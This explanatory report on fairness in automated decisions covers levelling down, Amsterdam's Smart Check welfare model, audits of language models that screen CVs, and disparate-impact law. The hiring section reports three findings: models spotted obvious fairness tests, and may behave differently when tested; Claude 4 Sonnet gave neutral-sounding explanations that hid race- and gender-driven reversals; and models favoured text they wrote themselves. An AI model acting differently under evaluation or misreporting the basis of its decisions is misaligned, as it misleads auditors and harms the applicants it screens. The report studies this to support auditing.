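Levelling down means closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a model that selects patients for lung cancer checks and misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. In a version with invented numbers, each group has 100 patients who will develop cancer and 10,000 who will not:

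| | Cancers caught, white patients | Cancers caught, Black patients | Cancers missed | Unneeded scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85 | 65 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Lower threshold for Black patients | 85 | 75 | 40 | 2,500 |
| Equal rates, levelling down | 75 | 75 | 50 | 2,200 |
| Equal rates, levelling up | 85 | 85 | 30 | 3,600 |

Lowering the threshold for Black patients catches ten more cancers. Raising it for white patients then makes the two rates equal, but ten more white patients go undiagnosed and no Black patient benefits.

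A method that equalises rates with the fewest total errors would select levelling down, with 2,250 errors, over levelling up, with 3,630, because it counts a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded scan. If the hospital counted each missed cancer as 100 unneeded scans, levelling down would be the worst of the four options and levelling up would be the better way to equalise. Most group metrics require two rates to be equal without specifying how high they should be, so optimising for accuracy determines the level. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore argue that the problem is not a flaw in a particular software tool.

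Their alternative is a minimum standard for every group. If the hospital required the model to catch at least 75 per cent of cancers in each group, the second row would pass, and there would be no reason to make white patients worse off. A gap of 10 points would remain, and someone would have to justify the choice of 75.

Another option is to do as well as possible for the worst-served group, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. By that standard, the option in the last row is best. It catches ten more cancers in Black patients than the option in the second row, but leads to 1,100 more unneeded scans. Better data or tests for Black patients could raise their detection rate without so many extra scans, but adjusting thresholds cannot provide either.

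Reducing a gap by withholding a benefit from the better-served group is easier to defend when the other group receives that benefit instead. Weerts and colleagues point out that if an employer has a fixed number of interviews, rejecting a candidate from one group frees an interview for a candidate from another. In cancer screening, however, missing a white patient's cancer does not help anyone else unless scans are scarce.

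### When the metric becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness metrics are particularly vulnerable to this because each one is a simple stand-in for a complicated moral idea. In the consumer-loan model, for example, equal rates of predicted default were supposed to indicate that poor borrowers were treated fairly, but the correction equalized the rates by predicting far more defaults for everybody. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that such metrics are useful warnings but a poor basis for choosing a model.

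Weerts and colleagues accept that optimising a metric can be justified if the developer knows why the groups differ. Suppose managers have marked down everyone in one group by about the same amount in their performance reviews, and a hiring model learns from those reviews. Lowering that group's threshold by the same amount corrects the error. But if a disease is equally common in two groups and causes fewer symptoms in one, equalising treatment rates would require doctors to treat more people in that group without knowing which of them are ill. If the treatment has severe side effects, this could do more harm than good. The measured gap could look the same in both cases, so the developer cannot decide from the data alone whether to close it.

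Wilms and Heitz instead propose choosing a better target. They assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome for the person affected, so treatment can count as a benefit to someone who is ill and a harm to someone who is not. Their approach also covers goals other than equality, such as minimum standards and helping the worst-off group. This removes some of the distortion, but someone has to set the values. Weerts and colleagues doubt that developers have the moral authority to do so alone, and want them at least to publish their reasoning.

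## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-screening model

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select benefit applications for investigation, in 2019. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the code and documents in 2023. The city handed them over at once and also ran the journalists' tests on real applicants' data. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The newsroom, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

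### The model and its training data

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening. A "positive" is therefore a flag for investigation, which burdens the applicant. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

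The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they were a likely proxy for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see which features produced a score. The model flagged cases that scored above 0.56. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether a flagged case deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

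The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The records also covered only people whom staff had chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

This mismatch affects what a score means. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, compared with 7 per cent of real applications. If deserving cases look the same in both settings, and so do the others, then

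real odds = odds implied by the score × 0.07/0.93

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 1.27 to 1, but if the true share were 7 per cent, the real odds would be about 0.1 to 1, a 9 per cent chance. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56 per cent, the city would then have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether the true share is 7 per cent.

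### The first model

For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants on the fourth, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The size of the gap also depends on the metric. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to justify an investigation were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants in the same position, but their false positive share was only 29 per cent higher.

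The figures also reveal the base rates. The false positive share divided by the false positive rate is the share of a group that did not deserve investigation:

Non-Dutch: 17.68/43.88 = 40 per cent, so the base rate is about 60 per cent

Dutch: 13.70/25.86 = 53 per cent, so the base rate is about 47 per cent

A flag therefore raised the chance that a case deserved investigation from 60 to 67 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and from 47 to 60 per cent for Dutch applicants. The model was a weak predictor for both groups, and weaker for non-Dutch applicants.

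These base rates are close to those in the training data and far too high to represent ordinary applicants. They also do not prove that non-Dutch applicants make more mistakes. If caseworkers had investigated Dutch people on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found a problem, and the recorded Dutch base rate would be lower for that reason alone.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

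Officials wanted each group to bear an equal part of the harm of being investigated without cause, so they chose to equalise the false positive share. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The choice disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. Even if the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7 per cent, and base rates had stayed the same, the false positive rates would have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch ones.

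### What reweighting changed

The city first tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

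The data scientists reweighted the training records to correct the gap by nationality, using the approach described in the previous section. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. They did not try to correct any other gap.

Reweighting achieved the city's chosen measure of fairness by making wrongful flags about equally common for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch ones. In internal tests, the model also seemed 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation. But the gap in false discovery rates, the share of flags that are wrong, grew substantially. Flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often, and reweighting lowers the evidence needed to flag Dutch applicants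 while raising it for non-Dutch ones.

Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference also increased after reweighting. The city missed this because, as a spokesperson later confirmed, its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

Amsterdam used weights to remove the difference in recorded base rates, regardless of whether it came from caseworkers' choices, real differences in people's paperwork or both. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) considers such corrections ineffective unless the developer first finds the cause of the difference. None of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector reported using such corrections.

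### Does closing one gap always widen another?

Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The impossibility theorems do not support a claim this strong. They rule out exact equality on certain combinations of metrics, but do not prevent all the gaps from shrinking together.

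Amsterdam's own figures can be used to construct a counterexample. Suppose better data had enabled the first model to catch 55 per cent of the Dutch cases that deserved investigation, up from 44 per cent, with no extra false positives. Suppose it had also cut the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants from 44 to 40 per cent without missing any more cases. With the base rates unchanged, every gap would be smaller:

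| Gap between the groups | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 18.5 points | 11.9 points |
| True positive rate | 14.8 points | 4.2 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 14.1 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 3.3 points |

The trade-off is much harder to avoid if the city cannot improve the predictions and can only change whom it flags. Even then, flagging somewhat fewer non-Dutch applicants would narrow the first four gaps in the table and usually widen only the gap in false discovery rates. It was also not mathematically necessary for parents to be worse off when the city corrected for nationality. The city could have included parenthood in the correction, though this might have made the model less accurate.

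### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry says April to July. The gaps reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22 per cent more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, and those prompted by the model were hardly more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers.

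The low threshold is a good explanation for the extra investigations. The model had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation, and in the pilot its ratio of false positives to false negatives was much higher than before. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reason the gaps reversed is less clear.

One possibility is that the applicants had changed. The reweighting had balanced wrongful flags among earlier applicants, but the same model could produce a new gap if the two groups' assets or housing histories had since changed. Overcorrecting for nationality would not fully explain the reversal, because the gap between men and women also reversed and the city had never corrected for sex.

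How staff judged cases may also have mattered. A flag counts as false if an investigator decides it was unnecessary, and investigators may decide differently when a real benefit is at stake. In the pilot, women and Dutch people received more of the wrongful flags, as they did when caseworkers chose the cases. This pattern is consistent with a cause outside the model, such as the mix of applicants or the investigators' judgements, but does not prove one.

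Chance could also explain part of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be about 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1, so the true rates could be equal.

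The published data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city sent Lighthouse Reports confusion matrices for eight ways of dividing applicants, such as by sex, citizenship or parenthood. These matrices cannot show how the model treated people in overlapping groups, such as migrant women. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that the city had altered any numbers and considers the results substantively the same.

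### Why the city stopped, and what critics wanted

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

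Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. He accepted that the city could not be certain it was not discriminating. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, later ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants again.

The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. A summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as "valuable input", but in March 2022, long before the pilot, the council had called for the experiment to end. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would apply even to a model with no gaps between groups.

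Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could disadvantage women with a migration background. He also questioned whether a government may use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Amnesty International (2023) considers it virtually impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) adds that risk profiling harms the right to a fair trial and the presumption of innocence.

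Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. This is a strong objection to treating the old process as the safe choice, but it does not show that Smart Check was better. In the pilot, the model had similar gaps between groups and led to more investigations.

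After the pilot, Gemeente Amsterdam told councillors in *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* that it could not prevent bias in handling applications, because everyone has biases. It planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affects whom its staff investigate. The random checks could also provide an estimate of how often ordinary Dutch and non-Dutch applications contain serious errors, which Smart Check's designers lacked.

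## Testing language models that screen people

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its own past investigations, so it could compare the model's flags with their results. An employer that asks a general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, to rank CVs has no such records. The model learned from a vast body of text that developers rarely disclose, not from the employer's past decisions. It scores applicants from a few sentences of instructions, and changing the wording can change the scores.

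The employer can still compare selection rates, but these are hard to interpret. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, gave GPT-3.5 the CVs and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. With a threshold of 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a threshold of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and with 3, the rates were nearly equal. It is impossible to tell from these rates whether the model reacted to race or to real differences in qualifications.

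### The paired test

Economists studying human employers faced the same difficulty, so they sent out fictitious applications. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that CVs with distinctively white names got 50 per cent more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than CVs with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3 percentage points. Patrick Kline and two colleagues later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 2.1 points.

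The version for language models has five steps:

1. Take a CV and a job advertisement.
2. Make copies of the CV that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name.
3. Give the model each copy in a separate request, with the same instructions.
4. Record the score or decision, and repeat with many CVs, names and jobs.
5. Compare the results within each set of copies.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of profiles for each. The model answered "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a phone interview, so a positive result is a benefit. GPT-3.5 gave both members of a pair the same answer 94 per cent of the time. It invited only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443, so

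gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only 5 per cent of the time.

The paired test applies counterfactual fairness literally, because it changes only the name on the CV.

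### Which groups the models favour

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. An employer can use them to find the CVs whose numbers are closest to those of a job advertisement. The researchers combined 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions with 120 names. According to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Women's names had an advantage in only 11.1 per cent, and Black men did worst. These percentages don't measure how large the advantages were.

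Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite pattern in eight chatbot-style models. They made eight versions of each teaching application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse school district with a mostly white one.

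Jiafu An and three colleagues found a third pattern when they had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100, as they report in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five models gave women higher scores, but most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 put Black women 0.38 points above white men and Black men 0.30 points below them. Even gaps this small can affect who advances, because many applicants score close to any threshold. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants, a Black man's chance of advancing would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a white man's.

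Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Most also favoured women. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of models first overcorrected and then became more precise, but they did not test this explanation.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) extended the test to lending and emergency medicine, using five recent models that included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked people side by side. A positive decision meant a job interview, an approved loan or faster medical attention. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

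This is good evidence that names had little or no effect on hiring decisions for these models and instructions. The evidence on credit and health is weaker because each field had only 12 underlying profiles, and the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one reported earlier for charitable aid.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because several of the studies that produced them tested versions of GPT-3.5. In one of these studies, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions.

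| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Gender favoured | Race favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invite or reject | Men | White |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate from 1 to 5 | Women | Black, Hispanic and Asian |
| VoxDev | Score from 0 to 100 | Women | Black among women, white among men |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men | No consistent pattern across models |

The table also weakens the claim that bias reversed between generations of models. Gao and colleagues included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and other researchers found that it favoured women and minorities when given a different task. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV-screening studies that disagree even though they tested the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

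Results also depend on the test materials. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, which race came out ahead in most tests depended on how they matched names for frequency in ordinary text. When they shortened the CVs, so that the name made up more of the text, the number of biased outcomes rose by 22.2 per cent. Keita and colleagues varied the wording as well as the names. Their male versions contained words such as "decisive" and their female versions words such as "empathetic", and every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. In a smaller test with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it played a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the adjectives.

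The wording of job advertisements can have an effect too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in a post. Ratings were lowest when the models played Black job seekers who had read an advertisement with subtly exclusionary language. Evidence from outside the United States is sparse. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one Indian study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another that found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

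Some of what looks like bias may be general instability. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that edits unrelated to demographics can change retrieval models' results as much as a change of race or gender. A careful test therefore also includes swapping one white name for another, to measure how much results change when the group stays the same. Comparing named CVs with nameless ones can be misleading. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated an underqualified CV lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, so a researcher who had tried only Black names could have mistaken a general effect of adding a name for racial bias.

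The order in which candidates are listed also distorts rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This was roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender on the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under names from four racial groups, and the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical content. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications and balance it across groups. The models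 then identified a fairness test in only 2 per cent of answers.

### When realistic details bring out a gap

Employers often instruct the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. The realistic tests added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached up to 12 percentage points and always favoured Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

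The effect was hard to predict. When given details about Meta and allowed to answer only yes or no, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers added the top-10-per-cent rule. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

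Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the signal of race or gender changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either trait. A reviewer who saw only one version of each CV would have found a plausible, neutral-sounding reason for the decision.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal calculations. As a model reads a CV, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about white people and over texts about Black people, and used the difference, after rescaling, as a direction u that represents race. They did the same for gender. During screening, they adjusted every list:

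v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the unit vector in the racial direction, v · u measures how far v points in that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the adjustment, v · u equals b for every candidate, so it no longer distinguishes them.

The adjustment reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open-weight models, and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, which deleting names would not hide. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot make the adjustment, because only the developer has access to the model's internal values. The tests left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups, so the adjustment may work less well in real recruitment.

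### Preference for machine-written CVs

Applicants also use language models, which creates an advantage unrelated to race or gender. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people wrote before such tools were common. Several models each rewrote the opening summary of every CV, then chose between their own version and the human one.

After adjusting for measures of writing quality, the researchers found that most of the larger models preferred their own text to human text by 67 to 82 per cent. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so a model at 82 per cent chooses its own summary 91 times out of 100 and the human one 9 times. Preferences between different models' summaries were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own text over a Llama model's, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference for its own.

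In simulated recruitment for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the models compared only summaries, not whole CVs. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own text by 17 to 63 per cent. An audit by race and sex would not test for this preference, though the preference could contribute to a gap between groups if one group uses these tools less.

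### Reviewers who follow biased recommendations

In one survey cited by the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no one without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection human review gives. The study recruited 528 Americans online and analysed 1,526 screening decisions. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

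Since participants had to pick three people, a valid shortlist always contained more candidates from one group than from the other. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| Simulated AI recommendations | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Shortlists with a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
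| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9% |

People matched moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even some participants who called the recommendations poor chose very differently after seeing them. Similarly, in the European experiment described at the start, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one.

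The design probably exaggerates the effect. When four candidates are equally good, participants can conveniently break the tie by following the recommendation, and they lose nothing by doing so. An experienced recruiter choosing between unequal candidates may rely on it less. The University of Washington also reports that bias fell by 13 per cent among people who first took a test of their unconscious associations. The paper describes this as a trend, and none of the underlying direct comparisons was statistically significant.

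### What identical CVs cannot reveal

Keita and colleagues note that a name suggests education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that marks down a distinctively Black name may be reacting partly to class. The applicant loses the job either way, but the remedy may differ. A test with other names from the same racial group could also give a different result. Adding memberships or languages to the CV makes the racial signal clearer, but an employer might consider some of these relevant to the job.

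The larger limitation of paired tests is that real applicants do not have identical CVs. Suppose a model invites 40 per cent of people without a career break and 20 per cent of people with one, whatever their names. A paired test, which changes only the name, would find no gender gap. But if 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have had a break, the model will invite 34 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men. Whether this gap is justified depends on whether a break predicts worse job performance, which a paired test cannot establish.

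In the Texas applications, Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues hardly changed the impact ratios between groups, and that a statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left. An employer therefore also needs the selection rates of its real applicants and evidence that the scores predict job performance. New York City's audit law requires some employers to publish those selection rates as impact ratios.

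## How the law tests for discrimination

Under the American legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be illegal because of its effects, regardless of intent. A court that hears such a complaint about a screening tool looks at selection rates and at evidence that the scores predict job performance. The theory dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they predicted performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991.

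### The three steps

1. The applicants show that a particular practice, such as a CV-screening model, causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

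The first step in a disparate-impact case is usually to compare selection rates, as demographic parity does, but a gap alone does not make an employer liable. An employer with very unequal rates still wins if its model measures ability to do the job and nobody can identify a less discriminatory model that works as well.

The second step often depends on the label. A model trained to imitate managers' past choices may predict those choices well, but the employer has to show that the scores relate to the work. A lender has an easier task, because default is close to what it wants to know.

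### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies published a rule of thumb for the first step in 1978. They generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disparity. Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a model invites 150 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 35 per cent, so

impact ratio = 35/50 = 0.70

which is below the cut-off. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, using the overall invitation rate of 44 per cent:

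0.15 / √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/300 + 1/200)) = 3.3

Courts have often treated a result above two or three as significant. The ratio and the significance test can disagree, because the ratio takes no account of the number of applicants:

| Applicants, men and women | Invited, men and women | Impact ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 and 3 | 0.60 | Easily |
| 300 and 200 | 150 and 70 | 0.70 | Very unlikely |
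| 10,000 and 10,000 | 5,000 and 4,500 | 0.90 | Practically impossible |

In the first row, inviting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.80 and the employer would pass. If an employer with ten applicants of each sex decided every invitation by tossing a coin, it would fail the rule 56 per cent of the time. The employer in the last row passes, although it would have invited 500 more women at the men's rate. The 1978 guidelines allow for both problems, so whether an employer passes the rule does not settle whether it discriminated. They discount large gaps based on small numbers, and they count smaller gaps that are significant both statistically and in practice.

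### Searching for a less discriminatory model

For most prediction tasks, many models are about equally accurate, because limited data cannot determine which of several related variables matters most and training often begins from random settings. Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

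Suppose two models assess the same 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. They agree about 920 people and disagree about 80. The first model approves 40 of those 80, 30 of them from A. The second approves the other 40, 30 of them from B. In each set of 40, half would repay.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 400 (80%) | 380 (76%) |
| Approved in B | 300 (60%) | 320 (64%) |
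| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correct decisions among the 80 | 40 | 40 |

The lender makes the same number of loans and has the same number of defaults with either model, so it would have trouble arguing that business necessity requires the first one.

In a search for such alternatives, the lender tries to

minimise the gap in approval rates, subject to error rate ≤ lowest achievable error rate + ε

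This reverses the constrained training described earlier, which minimised errors subject to a limit on the gap. A typical search has four stages:

1. The lender estimates applicants' race from surname and address, since it generally cannot ask, and calculates impact ratios for approvals and gaps in price.
2. It identifies the variables that contribute most to the gaps, then retrains the model without them or with substitutes.
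3. It trains many further versions with different settings, or with a penalty for disparity.
4. It compares the accuracy and disparity of every version on records not used in training, chooses one, and documents its reasons.

The lender uses group data to build and compare the models, but the model it deploys never receives an applicant's race or sex. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) still examined lenders for disparate impact. It reported that month that its examiners had used public software to find alternatives to some credit card lenders' models, and that these alternatives appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well.

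The size of ε causes disputes. The law firm Relman Colfax, which independently monitored the online lender Upstart for several years, identified a model with a smaller disparity for Black applicants, but the two sides could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should give up to use it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no formula can settle such questions and that courts need a standard of reasonableness. They also stress the need to test models on fresh data. If a lender trains 1,000 models and picks the one with the smallest gap on its test records, that gap will be small partly by chance and may reappear among new applicants.

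In employment cases, rejected applicants must propose a less discriminatory alternative, though they rarely have the model or the data. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a duty to search for one, because such models often exist and companies are best placed to find them. New Jersey has moved in this direction. According to a lawsuit described by Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, a rule the state's civil rights division adopted in December 2025 makes housing providers and home lenders prove that no less discriminatory option was available. The association also objects that challengers can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful.

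### Are separate thresholds themselves illegal?

An employer could also close a gap by setting a lower threshold for the group that the model selects less often. Congress largely ruled this out for employment tests in 1991, when it banned different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly bars lenders from considering these characteristics in credit decisions.

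The law is less clear on whether developers may use group data to choose a model that then applies one rule to everyone. Critics of this practice cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

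Pauline Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the firefighters had studied for a real exam and lost promotions they had earned, whereas nobody has a comparable claim to a draft model that a company never used. Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that using race inside an algorithm to improve its accuracy is not always illegal.

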